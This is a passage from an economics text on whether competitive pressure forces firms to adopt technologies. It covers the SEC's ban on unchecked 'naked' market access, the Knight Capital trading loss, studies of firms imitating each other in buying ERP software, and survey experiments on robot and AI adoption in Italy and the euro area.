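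The record fits this argument fairly well. The American stock exchanges that tried to slow trading were small and had little revenue from selling speed to lose. IEX, which built its business on the speed bump, handled less than 3 percent of American share trading in its first years as an exchange. NYSE American, a small sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange, copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. Regulators blocked or delayed other attempts, so the exchanges' own interests are only part of the explanation.

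Batch auctions have made some progress in Europe, where Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second. But these operate alongside continuous trading, where the race for speed continues unchanged. The Taiwan Stock Exchange moved in the opposite direction in March 2020, when it replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading.

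## Risk checks in automated trading

The race for speed also gave trading firms a reason to avoid safety checks. Before an order reaches an exchange, a broker's computers can test whether it looks like a mistake or exceeds what the client can afford. These checks take time, so some American brokers let fast clients trade without them. Other brokers refused and welcomed a ban, which the SEC, the US stock market regulator, imposed on all brokers in 2011. There is good evidence that some brokers disliked unchecked trading, but much less evidence that competition had pushed those same brokers into offering it.

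### What a pre-trade check does

Only brokers can be members of an American stock exchange. Everyone else trades through a broker, under its identification code, and the broker is legally responsible for every order sent under that code. A pre-trade check is software that tests orders before they reach the exchange and blocks any that fail. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the proposal that led to the ban, describes the main tests, which reject an order if its price is far from the market price, if it is implausibly large, if it seems to repeat an earlier order, or if it would take the client past a preset limit on total exposure.

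A price test would have stopped a trading error in Tokyo in 2005. A trader at Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each, which cost the firm at least $225 million.

The exposure limit matters more for algorithms, because each order from a faulty program may look normal. In the SEC's example, a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices the fault for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The software therefore has to count orders as they are sent, without waiting for them to lead to trades.

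The check adds delay because each order must pass through the broker's computers and wait while they compare it with the limits. The SEC expected this to take 200 to 500 microseconds for orders that had previously gone unchecked. Races in London are typically won by 5 to 10 microseconds, so a firm that accepted the delay when its rivals did not would have lost almost all of them.

### Trading without the checks

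Sponsored access let a client send orders to the exchange under its broker's code without passing them through the broker's computers. Some brokers relied on the client's assurance that it ran its own checks. Traders called the arrangement "naked" or "unfiltered" access when the broker applied no pre-trade checks. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared it to lending your car to a friend who has no licence (SEC press release, 2010).

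Nobody knew exactly how common naked access was. One report cited by the SEC (2010) put all sponsored access at half of daily trading in US shares, and another put naked access at 38 percent. Lime Brokerage (2010), a broker for automated traders, quoted estimates from 10 to 38 percent in a comment letter on the proposal. Even 10 percent is a large share of the market to go without a broker's checks.

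Some accidents had already happened. In September 2008, erroneous orders from a single firm briefly cut Google's share price by 93 percent. A year later, Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent warnings during the day, but Southwest reacted too slowly to stop the trading.

### Whether competition was the reason

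Clients wanted naked access mainly for its speed. WatersTechnology's *Aite* reported an estimate that an ordinary connection through a broker's systems took 4 to 8 milliseconds. By 2011 the typical price gap between Chicago and New York lasted about that long, so a trader with an ordinary connection would have missed many of these gaps.

Besides speed, sponsored access could get small firms better rates from exchanges, which paid more to brokers that brought in more trading. In March 2010, according to Lime, Nasdaq paid $0.00295 a share to members that supplied more than 95 million shares a day and $0.00200 to those that supplied fewer than 20 million. A small firm could get the higher rate by trading under a large broker's code, which also increased the broker's volume.

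The SEC did name competition as a danger. It wrote that some brokers had declined to offer naked access because of the risks, but that without a rule they could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. It also asked whether brokers competing on price would skimp on risk controls in a "race to the bottom". This was a forecast, as the brokers it described were still declining to offer naked access.

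Global Trading's *Land of Sponsored Access* reported that Lime, the technology firm FTEN and most of the largest investment banks had warned about the dangers of market access without risk checks. Critics also complained that unchecked access gave the firms selling it an unfair advantage, because it cost a fraction of the price of checked access. In a statement to the SEC, Lime Brokerage applauded the proposal to require checks for everyone. Lime sold a fast connection with checks built in, so a ban on unchecked access would also have removed its cheaper competitors.

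A broker could want a ban before competition had forced it to do anything. Suppose, for example, that skipping the checks costs it an average of 15 a year in accidents. The table shows its yearly profit after those losses.

| | All rivals run the checks | All rivals skip the checks |
|---|---|---|
| The broker runs the checks | 100 | 75 |
| The broker skips the checks | 90 | 85 |

If profits change evenly between the two extremes, the broker keeps the checks until half of its rivals have dropped them. When 38 percent have, it earns 90.5 with the checks and 88.1 without, so it keeps them. But it has already lost 9.5 to less careful rivals, which it would recover if dropping the checks were banned. Beyond half, it would drop the checks and end up with 85. That would be forced adoption, which the SEC feared. A broker whose clients cared more about speed might drop the checks whatever its rivals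 did.

The example also leaves out harm to others. The broker's accounts would not reflect harm to investors who sold Google shares at the wrong price or had their trades cancelled afterwards.

### What trading firms told the Chicago Fed

Carol Clark's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's interviews with more than 30 brokers, trading firms, exchange staff and technology suppliers about their controls. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others, and said they did so to reduce latency. This is the most direct evidence that the race for speed led firms to leave out safety measures, because it comes from the firms themselves.

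Haste affected the software too. A few firms put new strategies into use within minutes by adjusting old code. One firm added more checks after an algorithm ran out of control, but a bug introduced during the fix caused a second runaway algorithm. Runaway algorithms had occurred at every exchange, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, and two of the four clearing brokers, which settle their clients' trades.

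Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order, and Clark thought this might tempt them to check less. Others relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which did not always stop a faulty order before it led to a trade.

The interviews covered a small, non-random group, and Clark did not say how many firms "most" referred to. They also included futures markets, which the SEC does not regulate, so a firm that skipped checks was not necessarily breaking the SEC's rule. An order that escaped the trading firm's own checks might still have gone through the broker's or the exchange's.

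### One rule for every broker

All five SEC commissioners voted on 3 November 2010 to ban naked access, the practice of leaving risk checks to the client, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks before each order goes out. The broker must control these checks itself and review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

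The SEC's rule covered about 1,295 brokers and applied on every exchange. Nasdaq had just adopted its own requirements, but traders could have avoided these by sending their orders to another exchange. The SEC's rule also applied to brokers trading with their own money. A client could no longer avoid the checks by changing brokers or becoming a broker itself.

Most of the requirements took effect on 14 July 2011. The SEC (2011) gave brokers until 30 November to build the limits on credit and capital, because brokers needed more time to develop and test them.

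### Delays, costs and complaints

In its proposal, the SEC estimated that risk checks would cost each broker about $79,000 in the first year and $78,000 a year after that, mostly for software and compliance work. These sums are small for any broker serving high-frequency traders. Delay mattered more, and it proved smaller than the SEC had expected, at least at the fastest brokers. On the day of the vote, Lime Brokerage (2010) announced that its full set of checks added less than 10 microseconds. The announcement was an advertisement, and a 10-microsecond delay was still enough to decide a typical race in London if rivals did not have the same delay.

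*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* examined the effects of the credit and capital limits that took effect in November 2011. Besides making trading safer, the checks slowed orders and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. Market makers then had more time to update their offers after news, so they lost less to faster traders, and competition led them to pass on the whole saving to investors through lower trading costs. The firms whose strategies stopped working lost business. Because every broker faced the same deadline, it is harder to separate the rule's effect from other market changes that month.

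Some of the complaints were about which traders the rule would slow down. In Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated*, Adam Afshar, head of the trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, argued that the rule could create a two-tier market in which brokers traded faster than their customers. Lime supported the rule but had objected that a small broker trading through a larger one would have its orders checked twice. Lime wanted the two brokers to be allowed to split the checks.

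### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the loss, and Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight needed new code in its order router to take part. The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, programmers reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

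Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If switched on, Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the reused flag, which started Power Peg. Over 45 minutes it sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

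In one attempt to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which left the old code to run on those as well.

Several ordinary safeguards could have prevented the loss or limited it:

| Safeguard | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Nothing |
| Price limit | A limit of 9.5 percent from the best market price, which did not cover these orders because they had arrived before the market opened |
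| Exposure limit | A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, with no automatic stop when the account exceeded it |
| Monitoring | A screen that staff had to watch, which did not show the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |
| Error messages | 97 automatic emails before the market opened, which nobody acted on |
| Installing new code | No second person to check the work |

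Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Haste or carelessness

Knight may have rushed to meet a tight timetable, though the SEC did not blame the schedule. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, 29 days before launch, and Knight began installing its code only five days before launch. Knight handled orders for online brokers such as TD Ameritrade and Scottrade, and may have feared losing their business to rivals that were ready on the first day. But Knight could have started writing the code before the approval, and by joining a week late it would have missed one week of a pilot planned to last a year.

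Most of the faults were also much older than the programme. Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years and had not tested it after the change in 2005. Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed its controls and judged them sufficient, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. It fixed that problem but did not reconsider its controls more broadly.

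Carelessness explains more of Knight's accident than competitive haste does. Knight had no check at its router, the last point before an order reached the market. The SEC did not find that speed was the reason, though it could have been. Having a second person check the servers would not have slowed any orders. Knight had reason to be careful even without a rule, because it would bear most of the loss itself. Several clients also stopped sending it orders for a time after the accident.

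### A delay that every firm shares

A risk check makes a firm lose races only if its rivals avoid the delay. If every firm's orders are delayed equally, they arrive in the same sequence. Firms that would never add a check alone may therefore lose little when a rule requires it of everyone. Clark found that people at every stage of trading wanted regulators to set standards for risk management and monitor whether firms followed them. This is consistent with firms wanting the protection but not wanting to be the only ones slowed down.

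An exchange can achieve the same thing on its own market by running the checks itself, since this delays all its members equally. But Clark noted that exchanges differed in how many checks they ran and how long the checks took, so traders who wanted to avoid the delay still had an incentive to trade elsewhere.

The SEC's Market Access Rule required brokers to have risk checks, but brokers still competed on how fast the checks were. Lime's *Trade Execution*, a page aimed at high-frequency traders, advertises a mandatory check that takes "single-digit microseconds". Clients can easily measure a check's speed, but they may not learn how thorough it is until something goes wrong. Regulators have had to look for weak checks themselves. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, counted about $80 million in fines in the rule's first decade and complained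 that firms had to learn what the rule required from enforcement cases. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists firms without reasonable order limits or capital thresholds among the findings in its *Market Access Rule* guidance.

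## Enterprise resource planning software

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs a company's accounts, stock, orders and staff records in one system. Large companies around the world installed it in the 1990s and 2000s, often within a few years of their competitors. Managers in China and France told researchers that other firms' choices influenced them. In an experiment, some Canadian executives chose a product that their own staff had supposedly rated lower, because a competitor had chosen it. This is better evidence that firms copy one another than that competition forces them to adopt ERP, because a firm that copied its competitors might have lost nothing by not adopting it.

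### What the software replaces

Before ERP, a manufacturer typically had separate programs for accounting, purchasing, production and sales. A clerk might type the same order into several of them, and other staff had to reconcile the records when they didn't match. In an ERP system, all departments use one database. When a salesperson enters an order, the software can check the stock, schedule production and update the accounts, so it automates much of the clerical work of passing information between departments.

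The software comes with standard procedures built in, and a company has to adjust either the software or the way it works. A system from SAP, the German company that led the market, normally has about 25,000 business rules that specialists must set up, according to Saraf, Liang and colleagues (2007) in *Implementation Knowledge and the Assimilation of Enterprise Information Systems*. One rule might determine how a purchase order is recorded in the accounts. Installing the main modules takes two to five years, according to Leroux, Pupion and Sahut (2011) in *ERP Diffusion and Mimetic Behaviors*. In 1999 the research firm Meta Group surveyed 63 companies and put the average total cost at $15 million, including staff time and the first two years of use. The most expensive project cost $300 million.

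Abandoning an ERP system is also expensive. By the time the system is running, the company has converted its records, retrained its staff and stopped maintaining the old programs. Some firms have removed their systems anyway, but a firm disappointed with the software will usually keep it. A mistaken adoption can therefore last for years, and competitors may take the software's continued use as a sign of success.

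### Why so many firms bought it at once

Firms also adopted ERP for reasons unrelated to competitors. SAP's R/3 system, released in 1992, ran on networks of smaller computers instead of a mainframe, which made ERP practical for more firms. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies had to repair or replace them by the end of 1999, and replacing them with ERP solved the problem. If ERP costs 30 and repairing the old programs costs 12, the deadline reduces the extra cost of ERP to 18. The deadline was a shared shock because it lowered the extra cost for every firm with old software at the same time. European firms also had to prepare their accounts for the euro.

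Firms also adopted ERP because of their customers and suppliers. A large manufacturer that plans production by computer wants its suppliers to send reliable data on stock and deliveries, and may favour those that can. A supplier that buys ERP to keep such a customer is responding to pressure from the customer, which it might face even if no competing supplier had adopted ERP.

### Three kinds of pressure

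The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a general account of why organisations become alike in 1983. They distinguished three kinds of pressure, apart from competition for customers:

- Coercive pressure comes from organisations that a firm depends on, such as a government or a large customer.
- Mimetic pressure leads a firm that is unsure what to do to copy others that look successful or legitimate.
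- Normative pressure comes from professional training and networks, through which managers in different firms learn the same ideas of good practice.

In their account, these pressures make organisations more similar without necessarily making them more efficient. ERP is a plausible example of all three pressures, because its benefits were hard to predict, consultants recommended it to many firms in the same industry, and large customers could insist on it.

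Wang (2008), in *Assimilating IT Innovation*, examined these pressures using eleven years of survey data on Fortune 1000 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. Business partners and the wider climate of opinion both influenced how far companies took up ERP. The influence of partners depended on how widely people regarded ERP as normal and appropriate. A study of a single point in time would have missed this, because the same customer demand can have a different effect early and late in a technology's spread.

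### What managers said about their reasons

Liang, Saraf and colleagues (2007), in *Assimilation of enterprise systems*, studied how outside pressure affects the use of ERP after firms install it. Their data came from 77 Chinese clients of one software company, UFIDA. A manager at each firm reported how many of its business processes used the system, how many departments used it, and whether they used it for routine operations, management or decisions. On average, the firms ran 54 percent of their processes on it.

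Liang and colleagues measured mimetic pressure by asking whether competitors with ERP had benefited greatly and whether others in the industry, suppliers and customers thought well of those competitors. They concluded that this pressure works through senior managers. Managers who see successful adopters come to believe in ERP and take a more active part in the project, and the firm then uses the system more.

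The correlations Saraf and colleagues reported from the same data suggest that little of the link between mimetic pressure and ERP use passes through managers. Mimetic pressure had a correlation of 0.21 with managers' belief in ERP, which is too weak in a sample of 77 to rule out chance. Belief had a correlation of 0.39 with participation, and participation had a correlation of 0.52 with use. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of about 0.04 for the effect that passes through managers. The overall correlation between mimetic pressure and use was 0.39, so most of it must have some other explanation. One possible explanation is that the same person answered all the questions, and a manager who is enthusiastic about ERP may report both heavy use at their own firm and great benefits at competitors.

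The questions also come closer to measuring learning from competitors than fear of them. A manager who says that competitors have benefited greatly from ERP is describing evidence that it works. None of the three questions covered whether the firm had lost customers to those competitors.

Lai, Lai and Lowry (2016), in *Technology Evaluation and Imitation*, asked more directly about motives. They randomly selected 379 of about 1,800 Chinese firms that had installed ERP, and interviewed a manager, usually a senior executive, at 208 of them. The table shows how strongly the managers agreed with some of the possible reasons for adopting ERP, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

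| "Our firm adopted ERP because ..." | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| it would improve the integration of business processes | 4.2 |
| it would make the firm more competitive | 4.0 |
| the adopters in the industry are very large | 3.7 |
| most suppliers had adopted it | 3.5 |
| most competitors had adopted it | 3.4 |
| most customers had adopted it | 3.1 |

Managers agreed most with the reasons that reflect well on them, but they did not reject the others. Leroux and colleagues found a similar mix of reasons in France, where expected benefits were the deciding factor for most firms, yet more than half of them acknowledged the influence of leading companies in their industry.

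Lai and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, one for how much a firm imitated others and one for how much it evaluated the software on its merits. They related these scores to how much of the system each firm had installed, from only finance and personnel modules to a full suite. In the next table, an effect of 0.10 means that a firm scoring one standard deviation higher had installed about a tenth of a standard deviation more of the system.

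| Firms | Effect of imitation | Effect of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Few technical resources | 0.23 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Ample technical resources | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Uncertain market | 0.15 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Stable market | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Weak competition | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Intense competition | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Across all firms, the two effects are small and statistically indistinguishable. Adding both to the model raised the share of variation in adoption it explains from 14 to 18 percent. Both effects on how thoroughly firms used the system were 0.12.

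Firms in uncertain markets relied less on their own evaluation than firms in stable ones, perhaps because they could not make a useful one. They did not imitate more, contrary to what DiMaggio and Powell would lead us to expect.

The bottom two rows matter most for forced adoption. If firms had installed ERP to avoid losing customers, imitation should have had a stronger effect where competition was intense, but its effect was the same. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the many state-owned and protected firms in China, which have little to fear from rivals. That explanation is only partly convincing. A quarter of the firms were state-owned, and managers' average agreement that their business faced intense competition was 4.0 out of 5.

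### Two weaknesses of the surveys

Every firm in both Chinese surveys had already installed ERP. Researchers can use such samples to study how much of the system firms installed or used, but not why they adopted it, because there are no non-adopters for comparison. If 90 percent of adopters said that most of their competitors had ERP, this would be evidence of pressure from rivals only if a smaller share of non-adopters said the same.

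The second weakness is that managers reported on their own motives. Lai and colleagues asked them to answer as of the time of adoption, which could be years earlier, and checked answers against documents where they could, but minutes of meetings usually record the official reasons. A manager may prefer to say that the firm chose carefully, or may blame competitors for a project that went badly. Managers may also be unaware of what swayed them, which only an experiment can reveal.

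### An experiment on imitation

Tingling and Parent (2002), in *Mimetic Isomorphism and Technology Evaluation*, recruited 348 Canadian executives and managers with a role in buying technology and told them the study was about how companies evaluate products. Each participant saw a comparison of two new, incompatible products and was asked to imagine that their own organisation had carried it out. One product scored 161 out of 225 and the other 156.

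Some participants saw only the scores. Others also got a message saying they had heard at a trade show that a competitor chose the lower-rated product. The researchers assigned the messages in rotation as participants logged in to the website, so the groups should not have differed systematically.

| What participants learned about a competitor | Number of participants | Share choosing the lower-rated product |
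|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 9% |
| A competitor chose the lower-rated product | 93 | 27% |
| A high-performing competitor chose it | 97 | 37% |
| A competitor rejected the higher-rated product | 71 | 25% |

An unverified remark about one competitor changed the choice of about 18 in 100 participants, and a remark about a successful competitor changed the choice of about 28 in 100. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, but each effect is too large to be explained that way. Most participants still followed their own organisation's evaluation.

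This is the clearest evidence that a competitor's choice can override a firm's own assessment, because the groups differed only in what they heard. About 75 participants wrote or telephoned the researchers without being asked, and none mentioned the remark about the competitor. Nine had longer conversations, and none identified the remark as an important part of the case. If people in real companies are equally unaware of such influences, surveys that ask about motives will understate how much firms imitate each other.

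The participants may have been acting rationally. The products' scores were only five points apart, which Tingling and Parent considered within the margin of error of such an evaluation, and a successful competitor may know something the scores leave out. The invitation to the study also mentioned the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats, suggesting that only one product would survive. A buyer in that situation has good reason to choose what others are choosing, and may benefit from their choice.

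The experiment's evidence is limited because only about 10 percent of the people invited took part and the choice was hypothetical. Managers might be more careful with $15 million of their company's money. The experiment also tested which of two products managers would buy, not whether they would buy one at all. A firm could decide on its own to automate and then follow its competitors to a particular supplier.

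In *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices*, Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues ran a related experiment in which public employees chose between two systems that performed equally well. The employees tended to prefer whichever system coercive, mimetic or normative pressure favoured. Public bodies rarely lose customers to one another, so the result suggests that people imitate even without competition.

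### What happened to non-adopters

If competition forced firms to buy ERP, firms without it should have done worse. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, found that firms that invested in the software tended to perform better than non-adopters on many financial measures. Productivity slowed shortly after installation, but the stock market valued adopters more highly. The comparison does not show whether the difference arose because adopters gained or because non-adopters lost.

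Hunton, Lippincott and Reck (2003), in *Enterprise resource planning systems*, matched 63 adopters with similar firms that had not adopted and compared them over three years. Adopters had a better return on assets, meaning profit relative to everything the firm owns. Their return had not improved since before adoption, and the gap opened because the non-adopters' return fell.

These figures could reflect forced adoption, with firms spending millions to stay where they were while those that refused fell behind, but they could also arise without any rivalry. Suppose each firm earns a return of 10 percent. A general fall in prices could lower returns to 8 percent, while ERP saves adopters enough to add back 2 points. The same result could come from rivalry in a stable market if ERP lets adopters take business worth 2 points from non-adopters and the gain just covers the cost of the system. In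 both cases, adopters stay at 10 percent and non-adopters fall to 8.

Rivals' adoption hurt other firms only in the second case. Researchers could tell the cases apart by checking whether non-adopters declined more in markets where more of their competitors had ERP, as the French and Dutch studies did for robots. A comparison of matched pairs cannot show this. Non-adopters may also have been headed for worse results anyway, since a firm that expects hard times is less likely to start a long, expensive project.

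Installing ERP can take years, so comparing firms' performance at purchase and at first use helps show whether the software improved performance or successful firms simply bought it. If success led firms to buy ERP, they should already have been doing unusually well when they signed the contract. Among several hundred large American customers of one software company, performance had no clear relation to buying ERP but was higher once the system was running, which suggests that the software helped. Firms that did well with ERP then tended to buy related systems for managing suppliers and customers, so success also led to more adoption.

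Some ERP installations can be expensive failures even if adopters gain on average. The chocolate maker Hershey spent about $112 million on an ERP system and related software, partly because its old programs could not handle the year 2000. It cut the installation from a planned four years to 30 months and switched over in July 1999, just as retailers were placing their Halloween orders. Hershey had sweets in its warehouses but could not process and ship the orders properly, and it failed to deliver about $100 million worth. Its profit for the quarter fell by 19 percent from a year earlier. Hershey kept the system and eventually got it working. It had hurried mainly to meet the year-2000 deadline, which applied to every company, so rivals' adoption cannot explain the haste.

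### Copying and being forced

Firms that copy competitors and firms under competitive pressure both adopt because others have, but only firms under competitive pressure would lose customers by refusing. Suppose ERP costs a firm 12 and saves it 10, whatever other firms do. A manager sees five competitors install the system, concludes that it must save at least 15, and buys it. The firm's earnings fall from 100 to 98, although no competitor has taken any of its customers. The manager would not have bought the system knowing that it saved only 10.

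Better information would not help a firm that faces real competitive pressure. Even with exact figures, the owner in the earlier example of forced adoption would adopt once all the rivals had. Only restraint by those rivals would protect the firm.

Managers can also copy competitors to protect themselves. If an ERP project fails, a board will probably be more forgiving when every competitor has bought the same software. Copying is then in the manager's interest, even if the firm would do better not to adopt it. This private reason to adopt is the opposite of a preference cost.

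The ERP evidence better supports the idea that firms copy their competitors than the idea that competition forces them to adopt. The experiment shows that managers will follow a competitor even against their own evaluation, and intense competition did not strengthen imitation among the Chinese firms. The best evidence that competition forces adoption is the decline of non-adopters in the matched comparison, but the cause of that decline is uncertain.

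None of these researchers measured whether managers disliked ERP because it would replace clerks. Lai and colleagues do mention that the Chinese government sometimes discourages improvements at state-owned firms if they would cost jobs, so these firms' weak incentive to adopt ERP may partly reflect a wish to protect employment. If so, the state could act on that wish because it also shielded those firms from competition.

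No law or agreement stopped ERP from spreading, but it was hard to use, which slowed its effects. Firms in the UFIDA survey had finished installing their systems nearly two years earlier on average, yet still ran almost half of their processes without them. That may satisfy a firm that bought ERP to look modern, but a firm that bought it to match a competitor's costs would need to use it. How thoroughly firms use a technology is therefore a better guide to competitive pressure than how many have bought it.

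## Experiments that told firms what their competitors were doing

Surveys of ERP adopters could not show whether those firms would have bought the software if their competitors had not, and the Canadian executives who followed a competitor's choice were making a hypothetical purchase. Economists have since run experiments on real firms, correcting a random half of the firms' beliefs about how many competitors had adopted a technology. Italian firms that received the correction became more likely to plan to use robots, and firms in the euro area planned to devote more of their investment to AI. Ethiopian firms did not respond to news that their competitors had received management training. These experiments are the best evidence that competitors' adoption can change a firm's plans. They are much weaker evidence that firms follow out of fear, and none measured whether managers would rather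 not automate.

### The common design

The researchers add a few questions to a large business survey. They ask each firm what share of similar firms has already adopted the technology, then tell a random half the figure from an earlier round of the same survey. Finally, all the firms forecast their rivals' adoption and describe their own plans.

These experiments work only because firms know little about each other. A firm may advertise new technology to impress customers or hide it to keep an advantage, and what managers do hear soon goes out of date.

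### Robots and AI in Italy

Cullen and colleagues added questions to the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees, and 3,079 firms answered them. They divided firms into 22 groups by sector and size. Each informed firm learned what share of its group had reported in 2024 that they used AI or robots, or expected to by the end of that year. These shares ranged from 13 percent for larger hotels and restaurants to 61 percent for one group of larger manufacturers.

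Firms' own guesses averaged 13 percent, which was 24.6 points too low, and 93 percent of firms guessed at least 2.5 points too low. The survey figure included firms that only expected to adopt, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

| Italian firms | Uninformed | Informed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of rivals using AI or robots by 2027 | 19.3% | 27.4% | +8.1 points |
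| Plan to use robots by 2027 | 37.6% | 44.3% | +6.7 points |
| Plan to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data | 48.1% | 50.2% | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| Plan to use generative AI, which produces text or images | 52.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Informed firms still expected fewer adopters in 2027 than the survey had counted in 2024. Cullen and colleagues estimate that when firms revised their beliefs, they gave about a quarter of the weight to the new figure and the rest to their own earlier guess.

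If the information had no effect, a difference in robot plans of at least 6.7 points would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. That is only moderately strong evidence from a study that tested three technologies. The result is more convincing because, as expected, the effect was larger among the firms whose guesses were furthest below the figure. Their plans rose by 11.2 points, compared with 3.4 points among the rest, though the difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

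Firms may still respond to their rivals' use of AI, even though the experiment found no effect on AI plans. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a rise of 7 percentage points for predictive AI or 5 for generative AI. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use each kind, which left fewer firms to persuade. Cullen and colleagues also suggest that a rival's robots put more pressure on a firm than a rival's AI does, because firms with robots usually use them extensively, while most firms with AI were still trying it out.

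### Estimating one firm's reaction

Cullen and colleagues estimate that a firm's chance of planning to use robots rises by 0.704 percentage points for each extra percentage point of adoption it expects among its rivals.

Comparing firms by how many competitors they expect to adopt would mix this reaction with shared shocks. Among the uninformed firms, those that expected more adoption were more likely to plan to use robots and both kinds of AI, yet the experiment showed no effect on AI plans.

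The experiment avoids this problem by comparing firms that made the same mistake. Suppose two engineering firms with 60 employees each guess that 15 percent of their rivals use robots or AI. The survey figure for such firms was 59 percent, so both guesses are 44 points too low, but only one firm is told the figure. The estimates imply that the informed firm's forecast for 2027 will be about 15 points higher than the other firm's (44 × 0.339), and its chance of planning to use robots about 11 points higher (44 × 0.242), or roughly 0.7 points for each point of difference in the forecast. The published estimate combines such comparisons across errors of all sizes, giving the most weight to firms that were furthest off and changed their forecasts the most.

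If 100 firms each expected adoption among their rivals to be 10 percentage points higher, about seven more of them would plan to use robots. The other 93 would not change their plans, so any firms forced to adopt would be among the seven.

### If every firm reacted alike

The slope can also illustrate how adoption might feed on itself. Suppose a subsidy persuades one firm in every hundred to get robots, and all firms notice this and react with the average slope. Adoption rises by another 0.704 points, which leads to a further 0.704 × 0.704 = 0.496 points, and so on. The total is

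1 + 0.704 + 0.496 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 3.4

so the first push would end up multiplied about 3.4 times.

This is not a forecast, for three reasons. The Italian firms estimated the share of rivals using robots or AI, but only their robot plans responded, and a rival that already uses AI does not raise that share by adding robots. Firms also notice each other's purchases less readily than this assumes, since their guesses were 25 points too low. Finally, if firms respond because a rival's purchase is evidence that robots work, the later rounds should be weaker, because a firm that buys robots only because others did provides no new evidence.

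The result is also very sensitive to the slope, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1. A slope of 0.3 would multiply the first push by only 1.4. With a slope of 1 or more, each round of adoption would be at least as large as the one before, until few firms were left to adopt.

The slope also matters for the assurance game. An industry can have two stable outcomes, one with little adoption and one with a lot, only if firms' response is steeper than 1 over some range. If the slope were 0.704 throughout, firms' plans would match their expectations at only one level of adoption, so firms could not settle on a less automated outcome simply by reassuring one another. But 0.704 is an average, and the slope could be above 1 in places, so the Italian estimate is only weak evidence against an assurance game.

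### AI budgets in the euro area

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a similar experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries. They used a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission, and more than half of the firms had fewer than 15 employees. Each informed firm learned what share of firms of its size and sector had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy combined. On average, firms had underestimated the domestic share by 14 percentage points and the foreign share by 7.

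| Euro-area firms | Uninformed | Informed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of domestic rivals investing in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% | +4.3 points |
| Expected share of rivals in Germany, France and Italy investing in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% | +3.3 points |
| Share of the firm's own investment it plans to spend on AI | 8.33% | 10.13% | +1.8 points |

The informed firms planned to put about a fifth more of their investment into AI over the next twelve months. If the information had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

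Every informed firm received both figures, but some had badly misjudged their domestic rivals and others their foreign ones, so Baumann and colleagues could separate the two effects. For each point by which a firm had underestimated domestic rivals, the information raised its forecast for domestic rivals by 0.259 points, its forecast for foreign rivals by 0.036 points and its planned AI share by 0.140 points. For each point by which it had underestimated foreign rivals, the changes were 0.154, 0.434 and −0.009. If *a* is the response to expected domestic adoption and *b* the response to expected foreign adoption, then

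0.259*a* + 0.036*b* = 0.140

0.154*a* + 0.434*b* = −0.009

which gives *a* = 0.57 and *b* = −0.22. The foreign slope is not statistically different from zero. The domestic slope implies that a firm expecting 10 more points of AI investment among rivals in its own country would raise AI's share of its investment by 5.7 points. If it invests €1 million a year, that is an extra €57,000 for AI.

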